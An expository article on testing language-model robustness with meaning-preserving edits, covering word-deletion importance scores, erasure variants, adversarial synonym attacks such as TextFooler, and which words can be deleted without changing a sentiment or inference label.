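# Meaning-preserving changes to text for testing language models: deleting words and perturbing sentence vectors

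## Why noise that is harmless in an image is not harmless in a sentence

A robustness test checks whether a machine learning model still gives the right answer after a change to its input that should make no difference. The tester runs the model on the original and altered inputs and compares the answers. For a language model, the change might be a typo, a missing word or a rephrased question. People produce all of these every day, but benchmarks (the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models) mostly contain clean text, so a high benchmark score can overstate how well a model handles everyday writing.

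Large models still fail such tests. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied small edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging word-level edit, a category that includes typos and stray spaces, accuracy fell on average by 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 9.3% for GPT-5, two leading models of 2025. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figure may be worse than the model's best.)

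The target model $f$ is the one whose robustness the tester wants to measure. Its input is $x$, and the correct answer for that input is the label $y$, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A perturbation is a deliberate change of $x$ into $x'$, made to see how the model's output responds. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robust accuracy as the share of changed inputs for which $f(x') = y'$, where $y'$ is the correct label of the changed input. Most tests also assume that the change leaves the correct label the same, so $y' = y$.

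Nearly all the difficulty of testing with text comes from assuming that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the edit does change the correct answer, the model is right to change its answer too, and the tester is wrong to count this as a failure.

Testers can apply edits at random, to imitate ordinary noise, or search for an edit that does damage. A successful search produces an adversarial example, a changed input that gets a different output from the model than the original did. With either method, it helps to compare answers one by one. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a library of text edits from IBM, found that swapping easily confused words barely changed each tested model's overall accuracy, although it changed around fifty of each model's answers, including some from wrong to right.

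### What a small bound does for images

A model receives a digital picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Any of those numbers can go up or down slightly, and the change is hard to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on different data.

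Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small move would raise the loss. The method throws away everything about the gradient except its sign and moves every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. No value moves further than $\epsilon$, so the new picture lies inside the $\epsilon$-ball around $x$, the set of all pictures that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in every value. (Measured this way the "ball" is really a box, but the name has stuck.)

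Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such a small perturbation has an effect. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less, because the changes it adds to the sum mostly cancel.

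In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a version of this for convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, when the weights are random. For an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, one gradient step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is typically enough to flip a two-way decision. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so the step is about 1/388 the length of the image's vector, ignoring constant factors. Because the theorem covers untrained networks, it is evidence more about the architecture than about any classifier in use.

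For a tester, though, the bound is useful because every image within it keeps the original's label. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. If every value in a picture of a panda changes by that much, people still see the same picture, and the same is true of every other picture in the ball. One judgement about human eyesight is therefore enough to label an enormous number of changed inputs correctly, without anyone looking at them individually.

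That judgement can be wrong. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger $\epsilon$ flips more predictions but can leave a more visible difference. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues went as high as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. They defended the choice by arguing that each pixel is more or less "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the result. The argument works well for faint noise, but not for every change to a picture. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) note in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* that distortion or a change of lighting can alter what an image shows.

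### Text has no faint noise

A model that reads words receives each one as a position in a list, its vocabulary, so a word cannot be changed slightly. Adding one to the position of "good" gives whatever word happens to come next in the list. Programmers often write the position as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in it. Any two different words are then exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "bad" or "carburettor". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that such vectors do not admit an infinitesimal perturbation.

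Readers also notice changes to text more easily. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, base their work on the contrast between images, where small changes to many pixels can go unseen, and text, where "all changes are perceptible", even the replacement of a single word. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, more cautiously call a one-word or one-character flip "generally perceptible". They add that text has no standard measure of distance equivalent to $\epsilon$ for pixels.

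Some changes to text are exceptions, because the reader sees the same sentence while the model receives different character codes. Tran's catalogue includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and look-alike letters from other alphabets. These changes expose real weaknesses in how models handle text encoding, but they can't show whether a model copes with a sentence that has lost a word.

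A natural fix is to add the noise to embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a language model. These numbers are continuous, like pixel values. Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings during training, which reduced the error rate on a set of film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. But a shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so there is no sentence for a person to read, and nobody can check whether the label is still correct.

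Rounding the shifted vector to the nearest real word doesn't guarantee that the sentence keeps its meaning. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Embeddings learned from word patterns can place these words close together because both adjectives go with the same nouns, so a tester can't assume that swapping in a nearby word is harmless. Alzantot and colleagues also object that replacing every word with a neighbour without regard to syntax will make the sentence look odd, even if each swap is defensible.

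### The smallest edit can reverse the answer

The size of an edit to a sentence barely predicts how it affects the label. Visibility alone is not the problem, since a typo is visible and usually harmless.

Deleting "not" from the review "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good". The change is as small as a word-level edit can be and the result is grammatical, but the label goes from negative to positive. "This movie is pretty poor" differs from the original in four of its five words and has the same label. If a tester copied the image method and drew a ball containing every sentence within one word edit of the original, it would include the sentence with the opposite label and exclude the paraphrase. Widening the ball to four edits would include the paraphrase, but also a great deal of nonsense.

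Replacing a word can also change a sentence's meaning. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", after which the model should change its prediction. When they allowed only swaps between words with very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and barred function words, they found successful one- or two-word swaps for only 41 reviews, 2% of those their classifier had labelled correctly.

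Alzantot and colleagues had far more success with a looser limit, which let their program replace up to a fifth of the words in a review. The program tried synonyms and kept the combinations that pushed a sentiment classifier towards the wrong answer. It succeeded on 97% of reviews. In one of them, "terrible" became "horrific", "kids" became "youngsters", and the prediction changed from negative to positive. No bound guaranteed that the labels still held, so the team had 20 volunteers read 100 altered reviews. Of their answers, 92.3% matched the original sentiment, and some of the remainder is probably ordinary disagreement about reviews. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very different. The average was 2.23, which the team calls a small difference. But it is close to the middle of the scale, and someone testing images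 would expect an average much nearer 1.

### Counting the possible edits

Text does have the apparent advantage that its possible edits are finite. For example, a sentence might have 20 words and the model a vocabulary of 30,000, roughly the typical size for models of that period.

- Deleting exactly one word: 20 options.
- Replacing exactly one word with another: $20 \times 29{,}999 = 599{,}980$ options.
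- Deleting at least one word: each word either stays or goes, which makes $2^{20}$ combinations, less the one in which they all stay, so 1,048,575.

Replacing several words at once allows far more possible sentences. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) gives the number of changed sentences as $(T+1)^W - 1$, for $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each. With 20 words and ten synonyms per word, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

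A computer can run a model on 20 sentences quickly and on 600,000 given more time, but it can't determine which of them still deserve the original label. Labelling is much easier with images, because one decision covers the whole $\epsilon$-ball, even though it holds far more candidates than any of these lists. With text, the tester has to judge each candidate separately. Much of the appeal of single deletions is that they leave only 20 sentences to read.

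### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Researchers have used two criteria for what an edit should preserve, often without separating them. An edit is meaning-preserving if the text still says the same thing to a reader, and label-preserving if the correct answer for the task stays the same, even if some meaning is lost. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing the texts $x$ and $x'$ for the first and the labels $y$ and $y'$ for the second.

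Suppose a hotel review reads "Our room in Rome was spotless and the staff were kind". Deleting "in Rome" changes the meaning, because the reader no longer knows where the hotel is, but the review is still positive, so its sentiment label stays the same. If the task were to name the city, the same deletion would remove the answer.

Testers deliberately use this gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an invariance test, which applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the prediction to stay the same. One such test replaces place names in tweets about airlines, such as "Cuba" with "Canada". This changes what the tweet says but should not change its sentiment, yet Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these cases. The same kind of swap changes the label in another of the paper's tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Two duplicate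 questions about England's population stop being duplicates if "Turkey" replaces "England" in only one of them.

An edit can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, insert "not" into a question about which planet is known as the red one. The answer is still a planet, so the label stays the same if the task is to sort questions by the type of answer they call for. More rarely, an edit keeps the meaning but changes the label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect.

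Whether a deletion changes the label can also depend on a second text, so a tester can't always judge it from the edited text alone. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of saying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) uses the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" with the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. Deleting "wearing blue jean shorts" doesn't change that label. But if the hypothesis were "The man is wearing shorts", the same deletion would change the label from entailment to neither.

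A robustness test requires label preservation ($y' = y$). Meaning preservation is a stricter condition and usually a safe substitute, but papers do not always make clear which of the two they mean. Romanou and colleagues call an edit "semantics-preserving" if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it, which is label preservation. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% passed. Tran instead asked a language model whether the text still meant the same thing. Formatting edits scored 1.00, and word-level edits, which include typos and dropped function words, scored 0.74. The two studies used different texts and edits, so the gap between their figures is not purely due to the definitions, but readers who see "meaning-preserving" in a paper still need to check what the researchers asked.

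### Two responses

One response is to accept that edits are visible and change the words directly. The simplest way is to delete words, which Li and colleagues did to study models as early as 2016. The tester knows exactly which word was removed and can list every possible deletion, but the remaining sentence may be clumsy and its correct label may have changed.

The other approach is to make small changes possible again by representing whole sentences in a continuous space. Zhao and colleagues encode a sentence as a vector, move the vector slightly and decode it into a new, readable sentence, using a decoder trained to produce fluent text. But a small move doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. It may also change several words, so the tester can see what the edit was only after decoding.

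## How word erasure works

Word erasure means removing words from an input, or blanking their vectors, and observing the effect on the model. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) made it a general tool for studying neural networks that process language. They scored each word by how much worse the model does without it, and they searched for the smallest group of words whose removal changes the model's answer.

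### Scoring one word at a time

The score starts from the probability $P(c \mid e)$ that a model gives to the correct label $c$ of a text $e$. Its negative logarithm is

$$S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$$

This number is close to 0 when the model is confident of the correct label, and it grows as the probability falls. Let $S(e,c,\neg w)$ be the same quantity after erasing the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is the relative change in $S$, averaged over the set $E$ of test texts that contain the word:

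$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg w) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and erasing one word lowers this to 0.3. Then $S$ rises from 0.105 to 1.204, and the relative change is $(1.204 - 0.105)/0.105$, or about 10.4.

The paper prints the top of the fraction the other way round, as $S(e,c) - S(e,c,\neg w)$, which would give −10.4. But its tables give positive scores to words that the model needs, so the version above is the one that matches the results. (The paper also calls $S$ the log-likelihood, without the minus sign. Reading it that way doesn't solve the problem, because the sign then changes on both the top and the bottom of the fraction.)

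Li and colleagues scored words for three models that grade sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale, from very negative to very positive. The simplest was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. An LSTM adds gates that control what stays in the summary, and a Bi-LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. The Bi-LSTM graded 52.6% of sentences correctly, the LSTM 50.1% and the RNN 45.3%.

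| Erased word | Bi-LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

The words with the highest scores are mostly ones that a person would also pick. More accurate models tend to have higher scores, which Li and colleagues attribute to the gates. Some of the gap may instead come from the formula, which divides by the original $S$. This value is tiny when a model is confident, so confident models get very large scores. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 scores about 103, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.22 scores about 3.2. These scores are close to the highest and lowest in the "masterpiece" row, yet the falls are 64 and 48 percentage points. The score is therefore safer for ranking words within one model than for comparing models.

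Scores can also be negative, which means the model does better without the word. They can't go below −1, because $S$ can't fall below 0. The Bi-LSTM's lowest score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that calls a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. If a model gave the correct label a probability of 1%, an erasure with that score would raise it to 63%.

These cases help explain why a model goes wrong. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is a recommendation. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In both, the model seems to have given the word its usual sentiment even though the context reverses it. Other low scores came from irony, from concessions like the one about the performance, and from emotional words that describe the plot rather than the film's quality.

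The same formula works for a model's internal parts. Li and colleagues set single numbers in the word vectors to 0 and measured the effect on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. In GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, one number out of 50 dominated almost every task, and its size correlated with how common the word was. But when they removed that number and retrained the model, its accuracy at labelling parts of speech went from 91.2% to 91.5%. A high score therefore shows that a particular trained model relies on a feature, but a model retrained without that feature may do just as well.

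### Finding the smallest set that flips the answer

Single-word scores can miss evidence that a text repeats. If a hotel review calls the staff both "kind" and "helpful", erasing either word may change little, because the other is still there. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for a set of words $D$, as small as possible, whose removal changes the model's label:

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

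Here $L_e$ is the label the model gives the full text, $e-D$ is the text left after the removal, and $|D|$ is the number of words removed.

Finding the best $D$ for certain means trying combinations of words, and there are too many to try. The reviews in their experiment averaged 120 words, which gives $2^{120}-1$ sets of words, or about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$. Starting with the smallest sets helps only if a small one works. There are 120 single words, 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples, but about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten.

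Their substitute for exact search is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The program, called a policy, goes through the text and decides whether to remove each word ($z_t = 1$) or keep it ($z_t = 0$). At each word, it receives the sentiment model's own internal representation as input. The sentiment model stays fixed throughout. When the policy has finished, the sentiment model labels the remaining words, and the policy gets the reward

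$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}(L_{e-D} \neq L_e) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is 0 if the label stays the same. If the label flips, the term is 1 divided by the number of words removed, so removing four words gives 1/4. The second term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for each time the policy switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence $s$. Removing four neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence adds $2\gamma$ to the penalty, while removing four scattered words adds $8\gamma$, so the policy learns to remove whole phrases more often than scattered words.

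In training, the policy samples a set of decisions, and the algorithm makes those decisions more likely if their reward is higher than a baseline, which is another network's estimate of the usual reward for that text. The result only approximates the smallest set. If we ignore the penalty, always flipping the label by deleting four words gives the same average reward as flipping it half the time by deleting two, so a policy can get a high average reward and still sometimes fail to flip the label.

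The test used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews in which guests had rated separate aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues chose value, rooms, service and location. Guests who like one aspect tend to like the others, so for each aspect the team kept the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the average of the other ratings. They trained policies for two models, a Bi-LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention (learned weights on parts of the input) over both words and sentences.

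The policies mostly picked out phrases about the right aspect. Changing the Bi-LSTM's rating required deleting more words than changing the memory network's, and the deleted text sometimes concerned a different aspect or the hotel as a whole. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is better. They illustrate the difference with four sample reviews, which is thin evidence, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The Bi-LSTM gave the right rating for rooms in only 29.8% of reviews, compared with 39.4% for the memory network. An older type of classifier using only single words as features reached 42.0%. Many of the sets $D$ must therefore explain ratings that were wrong before any words were deleted.

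A later procedure called input reduction turns the problem round and removes as many words as possible while the answer stays the same.

### What "erase" can mean

Neither formula settles what the model receives in place of an erased word. Researchers have used at least five options:

- **Cutting the word out.** The text gets shorter and the words on either side become neighbours.
- **Zeroing its vector.** The text keeps its length, with a row of zeros where the word's embedding was. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, call this "deleting" a word, so the term in a paper doesn't always mean that the text got shorter.
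- **Inserting a placeholder.** BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, learned its trade by guessing words hidden behind a special mask token, and testers can put the same token in place of the erased word. Others use a token that stands for any unknown word.
- **Hiding the word from attention.** The word stays in the input, but the tester sets a switch that stops the rest of the network from using it.
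- **Averaging over substitutes.** A language model proposes words that could fill the gap, and the tester averages the target model's outputs over them.

Li and colleagues erase dimensions by setting vector entries to 0, and later researchers usually describe the group's word erasure in the same way. *Gender Bias in Explainability* describes an intermediate version that blanks only part of each token's vector (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit). *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs substitute a fixed baseline token to keep the length the same.

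### Strange text or an important word?

All of these options can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. If the output changes, the erased word may have been important, or the model may just be reacting to an odd input. Zhao and colleagues make a closely related complaint that erasure harms the integrity of the text.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem using the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their model gave the positive label a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which has index zero in the vocabulary, lowered this to 0.890. They measure importance by the change in base-2 log odds, which gives the comma a score of about 2.5, although it has nothing to do with whether the film is fun.

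Their remedy is the averaging method. For a text $x$ with its $i$-th token missing, written $x_{-i}$, they compute

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i}) \; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

The sum runs over every token $\tilde{x}_i$ that could fill the gap. The first factor is the target model's output with that token in place, and the second is the probability BERT gives the token in that context. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the positive probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

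BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and running the target model on all of them for every position is slow. Kim and colleagues found that they could skip tokens with a probability of 0.00001 or less and get almost identical scores. That still left an average of 791 runs per position, or nearly 16,000 for a 20-token sentence, compared with 20 for plain deletion.

The averaging method gave words with no sentiment a mean score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for zeroing. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring tokens in 700 sentences and plotted how quickly the model's confidence fell. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.4972 for averaging and 0.5284 for zeroing. The difference is small, and the test may favour averaging because its replacement tokens came from BERT, which the averaging method also relies on.

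Averaging also changes what is measured, because it estimates what the model would predict if the missing word were unknown. If the context makes an emotional word easy to guess, BERT will mostly put the same word back, so the word will get a low score even if the model relies on it heavily.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares the five options directly. It removes 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measures how far accuracy falls, assuming that a smaller fall means the input is closer to the model's training data. The mask token and the attention switch did best. Zeroing was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention switch. Averaging, which was meant to solve the out-of-distribution problem, was regularly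 more than 10 points worse than the best option.

This doesn't quite refute Kim and colleagues. When most of a review is missing, a language model has to fill in the rest, and it may produce a fluent review with the opposite verdict. Accuracy would then fall because the text is misleading, even if it is ordinary. Kim and colleagues stopped their test after replacing 20% of the tokens because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the text disappears.

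Hase and colleagues also restate the objection. For one trained model, they argue, the tester's replacement of a word is clearly what changed the output, but people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. For example, a version of BERT might be trained to label the sentiment of single words. Erasing the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. The model's output for that token depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values, and so does every importance score that uses this output as a reference point.

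Their own solution is to make erased text familiar to the model. During training, they add a copy of each input that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on erased inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between ways of erasing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly fine-tunes a model on masked text.

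This solution has two drawbacks for robustness testing. Testers usually want to examine a model as it is, and often can't retrain it. The added copies also keep their original label even when only one token in twenty is left, which trains the model to answer on fragments from which a person might not be able to tell the correct label.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They observe that blanking parts of an input often pushes predictions towards one class. They replace $z$, the list of raw scores that the model gives to the classes, with $Wz + b$, and choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answers on blanked inputs agree with the model's answers on the full ones. This takes little computation, and it reduced the skew on medical images, tables and exam questions. But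 a robustness tester could hardly use it, because it is fitted to remove the changes of answer that the tester wants to count.

The choice of erasure method matters even for large language models, which might handle clipped text better because they have seen headlines, notes and plenty of careless writing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation method ranked as most important, erased the rest, and checked whether the remaining tokens preserved the model's original prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. They erased tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts.

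For one Llama 3.2 model on an NLI task, the chosen tokens beat the random ones 86.4% of the time with cutting but only 42.6% of the time with filling, so the explanation looks good under one method and worse than chance under the other. For the same model on long film reviews, filling gave the higher figure, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for cutting. Changing the erasure method moved 5 of 28 such comparisons across the threshold for positive evidence. These tests erase four fifths of the text, so they probably exaggerate what happens when a single word is erased.

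Some researchers have stopped deleting words. Deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", so *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variants instead.

The objection that erased text is strange matters less in a robustness test than in an explanation. If people can still see that "movie bad" is a negative review, a model that classifies it as positive has made a mistake, whatever the cause. The strangeness matters mainly if no user would send such text.

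### Deletion as the first step of an attack

The most influential use of erasure scores in robustness testing is in TextFooler, a program that changes a model's answer by replacing words with near-synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Trying synonyms for every word would take many runs of the target model and change more of the text than necessary, so TextFooler first uses deletion to find the words worth replacing. The texts with deleted words are used only for this step.

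TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the prediction to another label, it adds the amount by which that label's score rose. For example, if the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other label rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the word's importance is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. TextFooler then sets aside common function words and replaces the remaining words in descending order of importance until the prediction changes. The search is black-box, meaning it uses only the target model's outputs.

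To measure how much the ranking contributes when BERT is the target, Jin and colleagues randomly chose which words to replace, keeping the share of replaced text the same.

| Task | Accuracy before attack | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| NLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

So deletion finds weak points well, even if the text it leaves is odd. An attack needs only a rough ranking of words, and scores that are all somewhat wrong can still provide one. The exact form of erasure may not matter much here either. In *TextFool*, an early draft by Jin, Jin and colleagues, the ranking step replaces each word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. The draft and the published paper report the same accuracy after attack in 14 of 15 text classification tests, although such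 a close match may mean that only the description changed, not the experiments.

Later testers have varied the ranking step. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, consider simple omission scores unreliable and prefer SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution over many combinations of present and absent words. SHAP also depends on removing words, so the out-of-distribution objection applies to it too. To save computing time, they rank the words with a small Polish model and damage the top-ranked words in texts given to larger models. Adding random letters to those words made about 35% of a Llama 3 model's correct answers on product reviews wrong.

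However, a word ranking borrowed from another model can mislead, because a word that strongly affects a small model's output may have little effect on the model being tested. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deletion across pairs of open and closed language models and found a median agreement score of 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words.

TextFooler deletes words to choose its targets, but Jin and colleagues reject single-word erasure for producing the final text because the resulting sentences sound unnatural. They check the replacements separately for meaning and grammar. The importance score includes no such check because Li and colleagues designed it to explain a model's decisions. In a footnote comparing their smallest-set method with the search for adversarial examples, Li and colleagues say that adversarial examples help detect a model's flaws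 but are usually unsuited to explaining how it reaches a decision.

When erasure is used to explain a prediction, the remaining words don't have to justify the original label. If a review's only praise is the word "masterpiece", the model's confidence should fall when that word is deleted, and the score correctly shows that the word was important. The policy also gets its reward for any flip, and often the easiest way to cause one is to remove the words that justified the label. Neither the score nor the reward accounts for how a reader would judge the remaining text.

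## Which words can be deleted without changing the right answer

A deletion test is fair only if a person reading the shortened text would still give it the original label. The tester therefore has to choose which words can be deleted and how many, and then deal with any deletions that change the correct label anyway.

### One sentence under two tasks

The sentence "The small hotel near the station was not clean" has a negative sentiment label as a review. It can also be the premise of an NLI pair, which is labeled entailment if the hypothesis is "The hotel was near the station".

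| Deleted from the sentence | Sentiment (was negative) | NLI (was entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | negative | entailment |
| "small" | negative | entailment |
| "near the station" | negative | neither |
| "not" | positive | entailment |
| "clean" | unclear | entailment |
| "hotel" | negative | unclear |

Only "The" and "small" can be deleted in both tasks without changing the right answer. Deleting "near the station" leaves the review plainly negative but removes the hotel's location from the premise. Deleting "not" reverses the review's sentiment but doesn't affect the hotel's location. If the hypothesis were "The hotel was small", "small" would have to stay too.

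In NLI, deleting a modifier usually makes a statement more general, so the original entails the shortened version. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing this kind of reasoning, gives the example that anyone who is "happily dancing" is also "dancing". *NeuralLog* (2021), a program that proves entailments step by step, deletes modifiers on the same principle. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The hotel has no clean rooms" does not entail "The hotel has no rooms", because the shorter sentence is the stronger claim.

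An entailment still holds if the hypothesis gets weaker or the premise gets stronger, and a contradiction still holds if either sentence gets stronger. The label "neither" has no such guarantee. For example, if the premise is "The hotel has a pool" and the hypothesis is "The hotel has a heated pool", deleting "heated" creates an entailment. Deleting a modifier from a sentence without negation usually makes the sentence weaker, so the only modifiers a tester can safely delete without checking each case are those in the hypothesis of an entailment pair. Even there, a few adjectives are exceptions. Deleting "fake" from "fake diamond" can change the label because a fake diamond is not a diamond.

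### Choosing the words

The simplest rule is to delete words at random. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) popularized this as a way to produce extra training data. To check that the labels still held, Wei and Zou ran original and altered sentences through a trained classifier and plotted its internal vectors in two dimensions, where the altered sentences landed close to their originals. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that ignores the word "not" would also put "The film is not good" next to "The film is good".

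The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines the "safety" of a change as the probability that it leaves the label correct. The survey classes random deletion as not label-preserving, but reports that deletion improved trained models more than synonym replacement, which is safer. Wrong labels distort the result of a test, although training can tolerate some of them.

Testers can make deletions safer by removing only stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "was" that carry little meaning alone. Standard lists of stop words also contain "not" and "no", so testers have to take these off the list first. Chokshi (2026) did so in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* when shortening 1,242 prompts for GPT-4o-mini, and also kept question words and names such as "The Hague".

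Deleting the remaining stop words shortened the prompts by 29.6%. Chokshi compared the model's answers before and after with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings and gives 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.913, compared with 0.978 for a control that only tidied spaces and punctuation, so some of the difference would have appeared without deleting any words. The answers changed most on questions that ask for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, which Chokshi attributes to the loss of small words that specify the situation. He did not measure whether the changed answers were wrong, and a story prompt can have many good answers.

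Deleting stop words can change a sentence's meaning even if the negations are kept. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives the example of "Cinderella looked for a slipper hidden in the castle". Changing "for" to "at" and "in" to "by" describes a different scene, but without stop words both versions become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". A stop-word list also treats a word the same way wherever it occurs. In *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of court opinions, deleting "and" raised a model's score by 0.0019 and deleting "or" lowered it by the same amount. The effects are tiny, but the two words are equally frequent and belong to the same part of speech, so a tester could not have used either property to choose which one to delete.

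A language model can also choose the deletions. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to delete stop words and punctuation only where this would not change the meaning. They then tested four open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, which hides facts in long passages of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 43.0% to 40.3% with GPT-4o's deletions, and to 36.5% with every stop word deleted.

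This suggests that models can do worse without words that a reader would not miss. However, Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report having people check GPT-4o's choices, and some of the results are odd. On BABILong, two of the four models did slightly worse with GPT-4o's selective deletions than when all stop words and punctuation were removed. If GPT-4o had deleted only a harmless subset of these, the models should have done better on its version. It may have cut other material from the long passages.

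*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while deleting every "a" made performance worse.

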